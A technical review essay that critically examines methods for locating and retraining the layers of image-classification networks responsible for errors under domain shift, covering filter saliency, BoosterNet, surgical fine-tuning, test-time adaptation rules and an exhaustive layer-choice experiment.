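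The result for POT-saliency is harder to interpret. Wang and Sato conclude that the wide spread of its filters across the blocks shows that the network isn't capturing important features. But random selection would put 47.5% of the filters outside conv5_x, compared with 60% for POT-saliency, so any method without a strong preference for one block would produce most of this spread. The SVHN test also left out the random choice of filters that Wang and Sato used as a control in their ImageNet pruning test, so it's unclear how much of the 6% a random set would have achieved.

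Conv1 departs most clearly from random selection. It supplied 4.6 times its share of the filters, although that is only 1.5 of the 20. The next block, conv2_x, supplied about a third of its share. If poor early features were the problem, we would expect both blocks to be overrepresented, and there is no obvious reason why the shift would affect conv1 and conv3_x but not the block between them.

The table also makes one of the repair results puzzling. Nearly all the filters chosen by filter saliency were in conv5_x, and on average only 0.8 of the top 20 came from an earlier block. Yet changing the chosen filters lowered confidence in the wrong class by up to 2%, while changing the high-gradient filters of conv5_x did almost nothing. If the repair test used sets of about 20 filters, the one from an earlier block may have produced much of the effect.

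### Missing comparisons

Wang and Sato place a similar table for ImageNet next to the one for SVHN. Comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of domain shift on the ranking, because the ImageNet table is for ResNet-50 and covers the top 25 filters, so the architecture changes along with the data. POT-saliency selected filters from the earliest blocks far more often on ImageNet, where there was no domain shift, than on SVHN. On ImageNet, it took 32.0% of its filters from conv1 and conv2_x, which together hold only 5.4% of ResNet-50's filters. On SVHN, it took 9.8% from the same two blocks, which hold 8.2% of ResNet-18's filters.

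A better experiment would have kept the network fixed and also ranked the filters behind its mistakes on MNIST. Networks of this kind misclassify about 1% of MNIST's 10,000 test images, which would provide roughly a hundred errors. If those errors produced the same division among blocks as the SVHN errors, the division would reflect the network and the ranking method rather than the shift.

The choice of reference images is a more basic problem. Wang and Sato estimated each filter's usual gradients from the SVHN training set, so "unusual" means unusual for a street photograph. A first-layer filter that works badly on every coloured image might have a gradient of 0.001 on a typical MNIST image and 0.5 on almost every SVHN image. Because 0.5 is ordinary for SVHN, the filter gets a low rank even though the shift affects it more than any other. Filters whose gradients vary a lot between SVHN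 images rank higher.

Using MNIST as the reference would avoid this, but gradients on well-classified MNIST images are close to zero. An SVHN error would therefore probably exceed the threshold by a wide margin in most filters, and the ranking would depend on extrapolation. An engineer with a labelled SVHN training set could also use it to retrain the network, so the ranking is more useful for understanding the errors than for fixing them with little effort.

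The gradient step also treats the filters unequally. Wang and Sato multiplied every gradient by the same learning rate, 0.001, so filters with larger gradients moved further. Filters also differ in size. A conv1 filter has 147 weights, while most conv5_x filters have 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608. For a small step, the fall in the loss is proportional to the sum of the squared gradients. Suppose the gradient is 0.03 for every weight of a conv1 filter and 0.003 for every weight of a conv5_x filter. The sums are then

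147 × 0.03² ≈ 0.132 and 4,608 × 0.003² ≈ 0.041,

so the step on the early filter lowers the loss about three times as much. With steps of equal length, as in the ImageNet test by Levin and colleagues, the fall is proportional to the square root of each sum, and the advantage shrinks to a factor of about 1.8. Relative gradient norm, which divides a gradient by the size of the weights, is another attempt to make layers comparable.

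These gradients are invented, and the balance between early and late gradients could be different in the MNIST network. If early gradients are larger there too, POT-saliency's advantage could come partly from longer steps, because it chose more early filters than the other two methods did. The failed update to conv5_x shows only that one short step on a few filters was not enough. A larger change to the whole block might have worked.

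*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), a later paper on repairing networks, finds that layers differ in how well they can be edited. Its method therefore selects a layer for each pattern of failure before making a small correction. A single clean example can be enough for this correction.

### PACS and artificial corruptions

Wang and Sato repeated the repair test on PACS, a set of 9,991 images in seven classes and four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on three of the styles, then took single gradient steps on its errors in the fourth.

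| Style held out | POT-saliency compared with filter saliency |
|---|---|
| Sketches | clearly better |
| Cartoons | clearly better |
| Art | about the same |
| Photographs | about the same |

They suggest the difference depends on how far the new style is from the training styles. Photographs and art have similar features, so training on one partly prepares a network for the other. Cartoons and sketches are far from the other styles, so the network has to change how it extracts features.

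PACS is a better test than the two digit collections in one respect, because the architecture stays the same while the shift changes. A pattern across four cases is still weak evidence, especially since the explanation came after the results. The fixed step is a problem here too, because a more distant style may produce larger gradients in early layers and so lengthen the steps on early filters.

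In a third experiment, Wang and Sato used the pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet validation images with artificial damage. They tested random noise, snow, pixelation and altered contrast, and the ranking methods performed about equally on all four. Because these are input-level shifts, one might have expected early filters to matter most. Wang and Sato again suggest that the good features a network learns from ImageNet make a bias towards late layers less harmful.

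This may be right, but the ImageNet-C test differs from the SVHN test in several ways. The training images are more varied, the network is deeper, and the corrupted images still show the original photographs. Wang and Sato also kept the reference gradient statistics from uncorrupted ImageNet images, whereas the SVHN test used statistics from the target distribution. A network trained on a small set of photographs and tested with the same corruptions would help separate these explanations.

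### BoosterNet: using the suspect filters without repairing them

Ranking filters can also help with domain shift without changing the original network. *BoosterNet* (Bayasi, Hamarneh and Garbi, CVPR 2022) ranks filters by "culpability" and passes the outputs of selected filters to a small second network.

Culpability uses activations instead of gradients. For one class, such as the digit 7, the calculation adds up a filter's activations over all positions in each image. It then averages these sums over misclassified sevens and subtracts the average over correctly classified sevens. If a filter's sum averages 50 on the misclassified images and 30 on the others, its score is 20 before a final rescaling. A high score means the filter is more active when the network gets a seven wrong than when it gets one right.

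This calculation uses only images from the source distribution, so the method needs no labels from the target distribution. But the scores describe mistakes the network makes without a shift, so they can't show which filters cause errors on street photographs or on images from another hospital.

The formula may also have a depth bias, opposite to that of filter saliency. It adds activations over the whole grid without dividing by the number of positions. In a ResNet-18 with standard input, conv1 has 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions and conv5_x has 49, so a difference of 0.01 per position adds up to about 125 in conv1 but only 0.49 in conv5_x. If a single ranking includes filters from all layers, those from early layers will tend to take both the highest and the lowest places. Bayasi and colleagues report their results by dataset and don't examine this effect.

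The digit experiment used the 15% of filters with the lowest culpability and the 35% with the highest. The second network learns from the outputs of both groups. In each round of training, it is updated on one part of these outputs and then tested on another part, which stands in for an unfamiliar domain. The final update uses the losses on both parts.

The selected filters differ from class to class, so a new image needs a provisional class before the second network can process it. A third network assigns it the class whose training images have the most similar representation. This choice doesn't have to be very reliable, since it was right for 65.8% of the digits, about 13 percentage points below the final accuracy.

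Bayasi and colleagues trained the original network on MNIST and tested it on three other digit collections: MNIST-M, which puts MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds, SYN, which consists of computer-generated digits, and USPS, which contains handwritten postcodes. They did not test on SVHN. They also trained on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in seven classes, and tested on four other skin datasets. The results with ResNet-18 were:

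| Test images | ResNet-18 alone | With BoosterNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (source) | 98.81% | 99.01% |
| MNIST-M | 16.95% | 76.21% |
| SYN | 8.13% | 51.06% |
| USPS | 18.42% | 83.62% |
| HAM10000 (source) | 83.75% | 85.54% |
| Dermofit | 30.86% | 72.64% |
| Derm7pt | 39.68% | 62.51% |
| MSK | 48.91% | 68.39% |
| UDA | 59.32% | 79.58% |

BoosterNet's large gains on digits are measured from surprisingly low starting accuracies, including 8.13% on SYN, which is worse than guessing. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* reports 54.8% on MNIST-M, 40.6% on SYN and 78.9% on USPS after ordinary training on only 10,000 MNIST images. Against those baselines, BoosterNet's advantage would be about 21, 10 and 5 percentage points. The training setups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a large part of the improvement comes from a weak baseline.

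Some methods that don't rank filters also do much better than the plain network. *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (Qiao, Zhao and Peng, 2020) generates artificial training images that differ strongly from the source images but keep their labels. In the comparison by Bayasi and colleagues, this method averaged 73.56% over the four collections of digits (including MNIST), against 79.07% for BoosterNet with a ResNet-50. *AdvST* (Zheng, Huai and Zhang, 2023) takes a similar approach, using familiar changes to colour and geometry that are adjusted to make the images as hard as possible for the network. It reports the best average results among the methods it compares on digits and PACS.

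Bayasi and colleagues tested whether the culpability ranking matters by replacing the selected filters with random ones. On digits, with ResNet-50, average accuracy was 37.15% without BoosterNet, 63.63% with random filters and 79.07% with ranked filters, so random filters gave more than 60% of the improvement that ranked filters did. On skin lesions, with ResNet-18, BoosterNet helped only with ranked filters, which raised average accuracy from 52.50% to 73.71%, while random filters lowered it to 48.53%.

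On the skin images, they also varied how many filters came from each end of the ranking. Using only the least culpable filters raised accuracy slightly, most on HAM10000. Using only the most culpable filters lowered accuracy on HAM10000 but raised it considerably on the other datasets. So the filters that were most active during mistakes on the source images carried information useful after the shift. Treating their high scores as a sign of a fault and switching them off might have lowered accuracy on the new images.

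## Retraining one block at a time on nine shifted datasets

Wang and Sato took only a single short gradient step on a small set of filters, so they couldn't tell whether a larger correction to the same layers would have worked. Lee and colleagues allowed larger corrections in their tests of surgical fine-tuning. They trained one block for at most 10 to 100 passes, depending on the dataset, over a small set of labelled target images. They then did the same with each of the other blocks and compared the results on new target images.

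In symbols, the network is a chain of layers with weights θ₁, …, θₙ, and S is the set of layers to retrain. The method solves

minimise L̂(θ₁, …, θₙ) over the θᵢ with i in S,

where L̂ is the loss on the labelled target images and the weights outside S stay fixed. Ordinary fine-tuning is the case where S contains every layer. When Lee and colleagues presented this work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023, a common approach was to retrain only the last few layers, on the assumption that earlier features carry over to new images. They also tried sets S near the input.

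Retraining every layer can always fit the labelled target images at least as well as retraining one block. But with only a few hundred images, a fully retrained network can also fit chance features of those images and lose some of what it learned from the source data. Lee and colleagues therefore expected the advantage of retraining a single block to depend on having little target data. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with artificial damage, retraining early layers helped even with one labelled image per class, and the advantage of retraining only the first block over full fine-tuning shrank as the number of images grew.

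### Nine datasets and the best block for each

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C have input-level shifts such as noise, blur and frost. In Living-17 (animals) and Entity-30 (a broader mix that includes vegetables), the target images show new subtypes of each class. CIFAR-Flip uses ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs but replaces each label y, a number from 0 to 9, with 9 − y. In CelebA, as in Waterbirds, a misleading clue stops working. The CelebA task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the clue is gender.

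The last two datasets have natural shifts. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, and FMoW contains satellite images from several parts of the world, with Africa as the target.

Lee and colleagues used a ResNet-26 with three blocks and a last layer for the two CIFAR tasks, a ResNet-50 for the other five tasks with an assigned level, and a vision transformer from CLIP for the natural shifts. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers in an embedding layer, and passes the lists through a series of blocks.

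| Dataset | Kind of shift | Labelled target images | No retraining | All layers | Best part | Which part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | input | 1,000 | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | first block |
| ImageNet-C | input | 5,000 | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | first block |
| Living-17 | feature | 850 | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | a middle block |
| Entity-30 | feature | 1,500 | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | a middle block |
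| CIFAR-Flip | output | not stated | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | last layer |
| Waterbirds | output | 400 | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | last layer |
| CelebA | output | 400 | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | last layer |
| Camelyon17 | natural | 100 | 86.2% | 92.3% | 95.6% | embedding layer |
| FMoW | natural | 62 | 35.5% | 38.9% | 44.9% | last three blocks |

The image counts leave out some of the labels the procedure needs. Lee and colleagues also used separate labelled target images to choose the learning rate and decide when to stop training, including another 100 for Camelyon17.

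The closer the shift is to the output, the closer the best block to retrain is to the output, as the names of the three levels suggest. The evidence is strongest on CIFAR-Flip, where reversing the order of the last layer's ten rows of weights, along with their offsets, corrects every flipped label. An earlier block would have to make aeroplanes (class 0) produce the features of trucks (class 9), and do something similar for every other pair.

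The gaps are smaller on the other datasets. On Living-17, the best block beat full fine-tuning by 0.4 points, with standard errors of 0.3 and 0.7, so that result gives no real reason to prefer a single block. Another problem is that both feature-level datasets regroup ImageNet classes, and the ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet before it saw the source images, so it had already learned from labelled pictures of the "new" subtypes. The middle-block result still held with a CLIP vision transformer on Living-17, where retraining the third of four blocks gave 86.1%, compared with 77.3% for all layers and 72.6% for the last layer.

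The prediction for feature-level shifts is also easier to satisfy than the other two, because a ResNet-50 has four blocks and a last layer, and three of these five candidates count as "middle". Lee and colleagues consider FMoW close to a feature-level shift because the shape and spacing of buildings differ between regions. The last three blocks of the transformer match the prediction only if "middle" includes everything before the last layer.

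The starting accuracies for Waterbirds (31.7%) and CelebA (27.8%) are also odd. A network that classified birds only by their background would score 50% on a target set with equal numbers in every group. The reported figures look more like accuracy on the worst group than the average accuracy that the paper describes.

### The same shifts with another optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Lee and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for the transformers in the table above. They repeated the experiments on the two natural shifts with AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. They also changed the optimiser for the source training, so the retraining started from a different network.

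| Retrained part | Camelyon17, SGD | Camelyon17, AdamW | FMoW, SGD | FMoW, AdamW | FMoW, AdamW, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 96.2% | 35.5% | 41.7% | 50.3% |
| All layers | 92.3% | 96.4% | 38.9% | 29.2% | 52.9% |
| Embedding layer | 95.6% | 96.9% | 36.0% | 41.8% | 50.1% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 95.0% | 39.8% | 26.7% | 51.6% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 96.6% | 44.9% | 46.1% | 52.4% |
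| Last layer | 90.1% | 96.7% | 36.9% | 42.6% | 52.3% |

On Camelyon17, the AdamW network scored higher before any retraining than the SGD network did after retraining its best block. Retraining the embedding layer still gave the highest score with AdamW, but its lead over retraining the last layer was only 0.2 points, compared with 5.5 with SGD. The hospitals were the same in both experiments, so the larger lead must have depended on how the network learned from the source images as well as on the shift.

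For FMoW, the last three blocks remained the best to retrain in the smaller network. In the larger one, full fine-tuning scored highest by half a point, which is less than its standard deviation of 1.2 points, and most of the candidates performed similarly.

### Adapting without labels

Lee and colleagues also looked for the effect in unlabelled test images, using a method called MEMO. For each image, MEMO makes slightly altered copies (32 in these experiments), averages the network's class probabilities over them, and changes the weights to reduce the entropy

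H = −Σ p̄ᶜ log p̄ᶜ,

where p̄ᶜ is the average probability of class c. The entropy is low when the network confidently gives the same class to all the copies. In the episodic version, the weights return to their original values after every image. In the online version, the changes accumulate.

| Adapted part | CIFAR-10-C, episodic | CIFAR-10-C, online | ImageNet-C, episodic | ImageNet-C, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
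| All layers | 71.7% | 69.7% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| First layer | 69.0% | 75.4% | 46.6% | 46.4% |
| First block, including the first layer | 69.0% | 75.3% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Last layer | 67.9% | 67.8% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

Without adaptation, accuracy was 67.8% on CIFAR-10-C and 46.5% on ImageNet-C. Adapting just the early layers worked better than adapting the whole network only when changes accumulated across images. When the network was reset after each image, adapting all layers worked best on both datasets. The collapse to 1.8% suggests that a network can lower its entropy by becoming confident about wrong answers, and that these changes add up over many images. Freezing most of the network limits the damage.

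Stability alone doesn't explain the early layers' gains, because adapting only the last layer was also stable and gained nothing. One likely reason is that the last layer can reduce the entropy just by enlarging its scores, without changing the top class. Adapting the early layers was stable and gained more than seven points on CIFAR-10-C, which supports the link with input-level shifts. But on ImageNet-C images with fog, online adaptation of the first layer alone lowered accuracy from 55.2% to 46.5%.

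### What each of two layers can express

Lee and colleagues proved for a simpler case that some shifts can be repaired in only one layer. They used the network f(x) = vᵀφ(Bx), where B is the first layer, v is the last layer and φ applies ReLU to each number. They assumed that source training had reduced the squared error to zero.

Their Proposition 1 concerns a change in the input. Every target input is x′ = Ax for some invertible matrix A, and the correct outputs stay the same. A new first layer BA⁻¹ always removes the error, because

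vᵀφ(BA⁻¹Ax) = vᵀφ(Bx) = y.

Changing only the last layer may not be enough. The proof uses A = −I, which reverses the sign of every input, and assumes that all entries of Bx are positive on the source data. On the target data they are all negative, so ReLU turns them into zeros and the output is 0 whatever v is. A photographic negative is nearly this case. The solution, BA⁻¹ = −B, is the same sign flip that Li and colleagues apply to the filters of conv1.

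Proposition 2 concerns a change in the labels. The inputs stay the same and every correct output is multiplied by a number t. The last layer tv then gives zero error. For a counterexample to first-layer retraining, let t = −1 and let v and the original outputs be positive. ReLU never produces negative numbers, so no choice of B can make the output negative. (The main text misprints the conclusion as a loss of zero. The appendix has the correct version, a loss above zero.)

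These counterexamples show that retraining the wrong layer can fail, but it doesn't always. If t = 2, doubling B works as well as doubling v, as in the halving example with two pixels. The propositions also establish only that suitable weights exist, and training on 100 images may not find them.

The condition on A excludes some of the corruptions in the experiments. A brightness change or a blur can be written as a matrix, but pixelation has no inverse, and random noise differs from image to image, so no fixed A describes it. A convolutional layer is also more limited than an arbitrary matrix B. Its small filters may not be able to undo a wide blur even if the blur has an inverse.

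### Why retraining everything can do worse

Theorem 1 of the same paper gives a case in which retraining only the first layer beats full fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues removed the ReLU, leaving the network f(x) = vᵀBx. Half of the target inputs come from the source distribution, and the other half are orthogonal to all source inputs. One linear rule gives the correct output for both halves. Training uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

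For any δ > 0, there are distributions and a number n of target examples such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(v_full(t), B_full(t)) > L(v_first(∞), B_first(∞)) = 0 at every time t.

Here L is the loss on the whole target distribution, "full" means training both layers, and "first" means training only B. So full fine-tuning never reaches zero loss, no matter when it stops.

A network with three inputs shows how this happens. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ and x₃ was always 0 in the source data. After source training, the network has v = 1 and B = (1, 1, 0.3). The 0.3 is left over from the random starting weights, since training didn't change the weight on an input that was always 0. The two target examples are (1, 0, 0) with output 1 and (0, 0, 1) with output 2.

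If only B changes, it moves to (1, 1, 2) and the network is correct for all inputs. If both layers change, v grows along with the third entry of B, because both raise the output on the second example. The second entry of B stays at 1, since neither example uses x₂. Gradient flow also keeps v² minus the sum of the squared entries of B constant, so v ends at about 1.48. After full fine-tuning, the network gets both examples exactly right, but it returns 1.48 for the input (0, 1, 0), where it previously returned the correct value of 1.

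The general proof uses the same two facts. If v changes, the output becomes wrong in some source direction that the examples didn't cover. If v has its old value, the conserved quantity forces B to have the same size in the new directions as it had at random initialisation, and the probability that this size is correct is zero.

The proof for full fine-tuning assumes a first layer with one output and more source dimensions than target examples. For first-layer retraining to succeed, the number of target examples, n, must exceed 10 · d · log(2/δ), where d is the number of new dimensions. With d = 2 and δ = 0.05, this requires at least 74 examples and a source distribution with at least 75 dimensions. The theorem sets no minimum on the error of full fine-tuning, which could be tiny. It explains how unnecessary changes to a later layer can do harm, but real photographs with noise or frost don't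 divide neatly into old and new directions.

### Noise added to one block at a time

Lee and colleagues tested four faults in a ResNet-26 trained on CIFAR-10, including the damaged last layer described earlier. For each fault, they added noise to one part of the network and then retrained one part at a time on the CIFAR-10 test images.

| Retrained part | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
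|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Second block | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
| Third block | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| All layers | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

Retraining the noisy part restored accuracy to about 92% in all four cases. For noise in the first or second block, no other single part came close. Lee and colleagues conclude that retraining the responsible part works better than retraining any other, but the tie in the last column is an exception.

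The third block can make up for a noisy last layer because it controls what that layer receives. If W is the original last layer, W′ the noisy one and r the original activations, the block only has to learn new activations r′ for which W′r′ is close to Wr. The last layer reduces many channels to ten scores, so many different r′ satisfy this. Retraining the last layer to make up for a noisy third block is harder. It reached only 62.0%, presumably because a weighted sum could no longer separate some of the classes.

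The best block to retrain is therefore evidence of an error's cause, but not proof, since retraining the third block can succeed whether the fault is in that block or in the last layer. The results for all the blocks are more informative than the best one alone. If retraining the last layer gives 62%, the fault is probably in the third block, and if it gives 92%, the last layer is the better guess.

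On CIFAR-Flip, the last layer had learned its task correctly before the experimenters changed the labels. Retraining it successfully shows where a correction is easiest to make with the available images. The AdamW results show that the best place to make the correction can also depend on how the network was trained earlier.

### Choosing the layers from their gradients

Trying every block takes one training run per block. Lee and colleagues tested two rules that need only a single run. Auto-RGN uses relative gradient norm,

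RGN = ‖g‖₂ / ‖θ‖₂,

where θ is one set of weights, g is its gradient and ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squares. Weights with a norm of 10 and a gradient norm of 0.5 get a value of 0.05, while weights with a norm of 1 and a gradient norm of 0.2 get 0.2. In each pass over the data, Auto-RGN rescales these values to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the learning rate by them. So it doesn't choose one block but trains the layers at different speeds.

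Auto-SNR uses a signal-to-noise ratio and freezes all layers below a threshold. The paper defines it as

SNR = Eᵢ[ Avgⱼ(gᵢⱼ)² / Varⱼ(gᵢⱼ) ],

where gᵢⱼ is the gradient of weight j on image i. As printed, this compares the weights with each other on one image. The description speaks of noise "across different inputs", so the indices were probably meant to be the other way round, with the mean and variance taken over images. A weight then has a high ratio if most images push it in the same direction.

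| Dataset | All layers | Auto-SNR | Auto-RGN | Best single part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 79.9% | 80.9% | 81.4% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 50.7% | 49.9% | 51.2% | 51.6% |
| Living-17 | 92.8% | 93.5% | 93.5% | 93.2% |
| Entity-30 | 79.3% | 77.3% | 80.6% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-Flip | 85.9% | 17.3% | 87.7% | 93.8% |
| Waterbirds | 88.0% | 86.3% | 88.0% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 82.2% | 78.5% | 82.2% | 86.2% |

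Auto-RGN was at least as good as full fine-tuning on all seven datasets. On the two input-level shifts, it achieved a little over half of the best block's improvement. It achieved none on Waterbirds and CelebA and less than a quarter on CIFAR-Flip, although the right choice for these shifts was simply the last layer.

Auto-SNR did worse than full fine-tuning on five of the seven datasets. It scored only 17.3% on CIFAR-Flip, where training the last layer alone would have given 93.8%, so it probably froze that layer. Lee and colleagues say only that the rule struggles to find the most effective layers.

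Auto-RGN did better with the planted faults, reaching between 92.0% and 92.8% in all four cases. It gave the noisy part higher learning rates than the rest. Random noise usually makes weights larger, which lowers the ratio of gradient size to weight size, so the gradients must have grown by more than the weights did. A rule that can find a heavily damaged block may still fail to find the best layers for a natural shift, and a later exhaustive test of a gradient-based choice gave a negative result.

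*Study of Training Dynamics for Memory-Constrained Fine-Tuning* (2025) ranks the layers of a small convolutional network by gradient norm, adjusted for each layer's memory use rather than the size of its weights. The resulting profile was much the same across tasks and throughout training. If relative gradient norm behaves similarly, a high value may reflect the architecture more than the shift.

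### Later tests of the link between shift and layer

Ambekar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) provide the closest later support in *GeneralizeFormer*. They trained a transformer to produce new weights for a ResNet-18 from each batch of unlabelled target images, replacing only the last layer and the batch normalisation scales and offsets. The new weights differed from the old ones mainly in early layers when the style changed, in middle layers when there were new subtypes, and in late layers when the training data had linked certain classes with certain styles. In the last case, the early layers also changed because the style of the images had shifted.

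However, these are distances between weights, and a large change isn't necessarily useful. Ambekar and colleagues also measured accuracy after replacing only some of the weights. One of their datasets was Office-Home, which contains household objects and whose shift they classify as input-level. Accuracy on it rose from 61.0% with no change to 65.7% with the last layer replaced, and to 64.8% with the batch-normalisation weights replaced. They suggest that the last layer matters more for Office-Home because it has 65 classes. If so, the best weights to replace depend on the number of classes as well as the kind of shift.

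Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, extended the idea to five robot-control models that take in camera images and written instructions. They retrained one region of a model at a time and measured how far its weights moved relative to their original size. A new visual appearance mainly changed the weights in the vision part, rephrased instructions changed those in the language part, and unfamiliar objects changed those in both the vision part and the part that produces actions. All five models showed this pattern. It is less surprising in these models than in an image classifier, because images and instructions enter through different parts of the network. Syed and colleagues describe their measure as a proxy for how much adaptation a region needs, not a measure of "causal necessity".

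For image corruptions, two studies of small networks agree that a few layers matter much more than the others. In *FORGE*, Rehan, Ali and colleagues (2026) adapted a ResNet-20 to CIFAR-10-C by rescaling each channel to the mean and spread it had on clean images. Rescaling a single layer recovered between 0.4 and 17 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the layer. Rescaling three of the 21 layers gave 93% of the full benefit, even though they chose those layers using different corruptions from the ones in the test. The useful layers were therefore largely the same across corruptions. This fits the idea that input-level shifts share a common remedy, but these could also be the layers that matter most in this network under any shift.

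*LeanTTA* (2025) locates the important layers near the input. Leaving early layers out of the adaptation on corrupted CIFAR images reduced the gain in accuracy. But the statistics of the deeper layers had mostly moved further from their training values, so choosing the layers with the largest drift would have missed the ones where adaptation helped most.

Other results on corruptions don't favour early layers. *Mint* (2025) adapted a CLIP vision transformer to CIFAR-10-C without labels and got 63.6% by updating the first layer, 63.4% by updating the last block, and 71.0% by updating the normalisation layers at all depths. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) also finds that methods which update normalisation layers do best on corruptions but are less competitive on natural shifts. Both studies support the view that the best remedy depends on the shift. But a small change throughout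 the network worked best on corruptions, and an experiment that retrains one block at a time can't detect that.

*WISE-ATTA* (2026) describes a method in which a person occasionally labels a single test image. Updating only the last layer was the most stable way to learn from that label, and updating intermediate or deeper layers often lowered accuracy. The method is meant for corruptions as well as sketches and other style changes, so this result conflicts with a general rule that early layers should be updated for corruptions. Lee and colleagues had at least one image of every class to learn from, and a single label may be too little to retrain a convolution safely.

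The clearest evidence that the shift alone doesn't determine the best block comes from Sahoo, ElAraby and colleagues (2024), in *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation*. They adapted one block of a ResNet-18 at a time on PACS and three other datasets, using two losses that need no labels. One treats the network's own predictions as correct labels. The other, called SHOT, also rewards predictions that are confident for each image and varied over the whole set. The best block changed from one shift to another, as Lee and colleagues would expect, but it could also change with the loss when the network, images and shift stayed the same.

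Accuracy depended heavily on which block was retrained. On a selection of shifts, it averaged 64.1% after retraining the best block, 43.5% after retraining the worst and 53.6% after retraining all blocks. Sahoo and colleagues picked those shifts because the blocks differed most on them, so the gap would be smaller on an ordinary sample of shifts.

They also tried the two automatic rules with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Averaged over the four datasets, Auto-RGN beat adapting all layers for both networks and both losses, but it beat the unadapted network in only one of those four combinations. Auto-SNR never did. Their own rule, GALA, looks at direction instead of size. For each layer, it takes the proposed change u and the total change d made so far (since the last of its regular resets) and computes

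cos α = u · (u + d) / (‖u‖ ‖u + d‖).

The value is close to 1 if the new change is in the same direction as the earlier ones. GALA updates only the layer with the highest value, and skips the image if no layer's value exceeds a threshold. GALA beat the unadapted network by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points in each of the four combinations.

Other methods use different criteria to select layers. *Hierarchical Adaptive networks with Task vectors for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) selects the layer with the lowest gradient norm, on the grounds that it fits the new images best, whereas Auto-RGN favours high values. They differ partly because the first method also uses the selected layer to make the prediction. *Exploring Test Time Adaptation for Subcortical Segmentation of the Fetal Brain* (2025) updates the layers whose activations differ most in magnitude between source and target images. *ZOTTA*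 (2026) chooses layers by how the activations of 64 source images and 64 target images cluster at each layer of a vision transformer.

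## Testing a layer diagnosis against all 35 possible choices

Lee and colleagues could compare every block because they retrained one at a time, which takes only a few runs per network. The number of possible choices grows quickly when several parts may be retrained together, but Pasichnyk tried them all for one small network in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*. This single-author preprint from a data-labelling company was first posted in March 2026 and later revised. Most of the paper is about momentum (the share of each weight update that training carries over to the next), but its side experiment on layers is an unusually strict test of choosing layers by their gradients.

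### From 452 errors to three groups of layers

Pasichnyk trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and it misclassified 452 of the 10,000 test images. The software divides this network into seven groups, and Pasichnyk calculated each group's gradient norm on the misclassified images. The last two columns below are not from the paper. They assume the usual version of ResNet-18 for small images, whose first filters cover 3 by 3 pixels, and a norm taken over all the weights in a group.

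| Group | Name in the software | Gradient norm | Number of weights | Typical gradient per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv4_x | layer3 | 10.56 | 2.1 million | 0.007 |
| conv1 | conv1 | 9.14 | 1,728 | 0.22 |
| conv3_x | layer2 | 8.58 | 526,000 | 0.012 |
| conv2_x | layer1 | 7.43 | 148,000 | 0.019 |
| conv5_x | layer4 | 7.38 | 8.4 million | 0.003 |
| first batch normalisation | bn1 | 4.99 | 128 | 0.44 |
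| final layer | fc | 0.86 | 5,130 | 0.012 |

The diagnosis flags every group whose norm is above the median, here conv4_x, conv1 and conv3_x. With seven groups and no ties, this rule always flags three, so it can't single out one faulty group or show that none stands out.

The ranking also depends on how many weights each group has, because the norm sums squared gradients over all of them. Dividing the norm by the square root of the number of weights gives the typical gradient per weight, which moves conv4_x from first place to sixth and the first batch normalisation from sixth to first. Neither ranking is obviously the right one, and relative gradient norm, which divides by the magnitude of the weights instead, would give a third. Dividing isn't always an improvement, though. When *Study of Training Dynamics for Memory-Constrained Fine-Tuning* compared ways of choosing channels to retrain,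 the raw norm beat both the relative norm and random choice for part of the range of layers tested.

Pasichnyk then retrained the three flagged groups for 30 passes over the data, with the other four frozen. This corrected 55 errors and introduced 49 new ones, so the total fell from 452 to 446 and accuracy rose from 95.48% to 95.54%. The training loss was only 0.0018 after the first pass, or a probability of about 99.8% for the correct class. The network had almost nothing left to learn from the training images, which may explain the small gain.

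The paper also attributes particular confusions to particular groups. For example, it attributes horses being classified as birds to conv1, on the grounds that a green background dominates the image. The repair can't confirm such explanations because it changed three groups at once, and any of those changes could have corrected the error.

### The diagnosed choice among all the others

For the exhaustive test, Pasichnyk used a second trained network with 453 errors, on which the diagnosis flagged the same three groups. There are

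(7 × 6 × 5) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 35

ways to choose three groups out of seven. Pasichnyk retrained the network in the same way for each choice and counted the net number of errors fixed, meaning corrected errors minus new ones.

| Choice of three groups | Net errors fixed |
|---|---|
| Best of the 35 | +18 |
| Diagnosed choice | +7 |
| Average of the 15 choices that include conv4_x | +6.2 |
| Average of all 35 | +1.9 |
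| Average of the 20 choices without conv4_x | −1.4 |
| Worst of the 35 | −20 |

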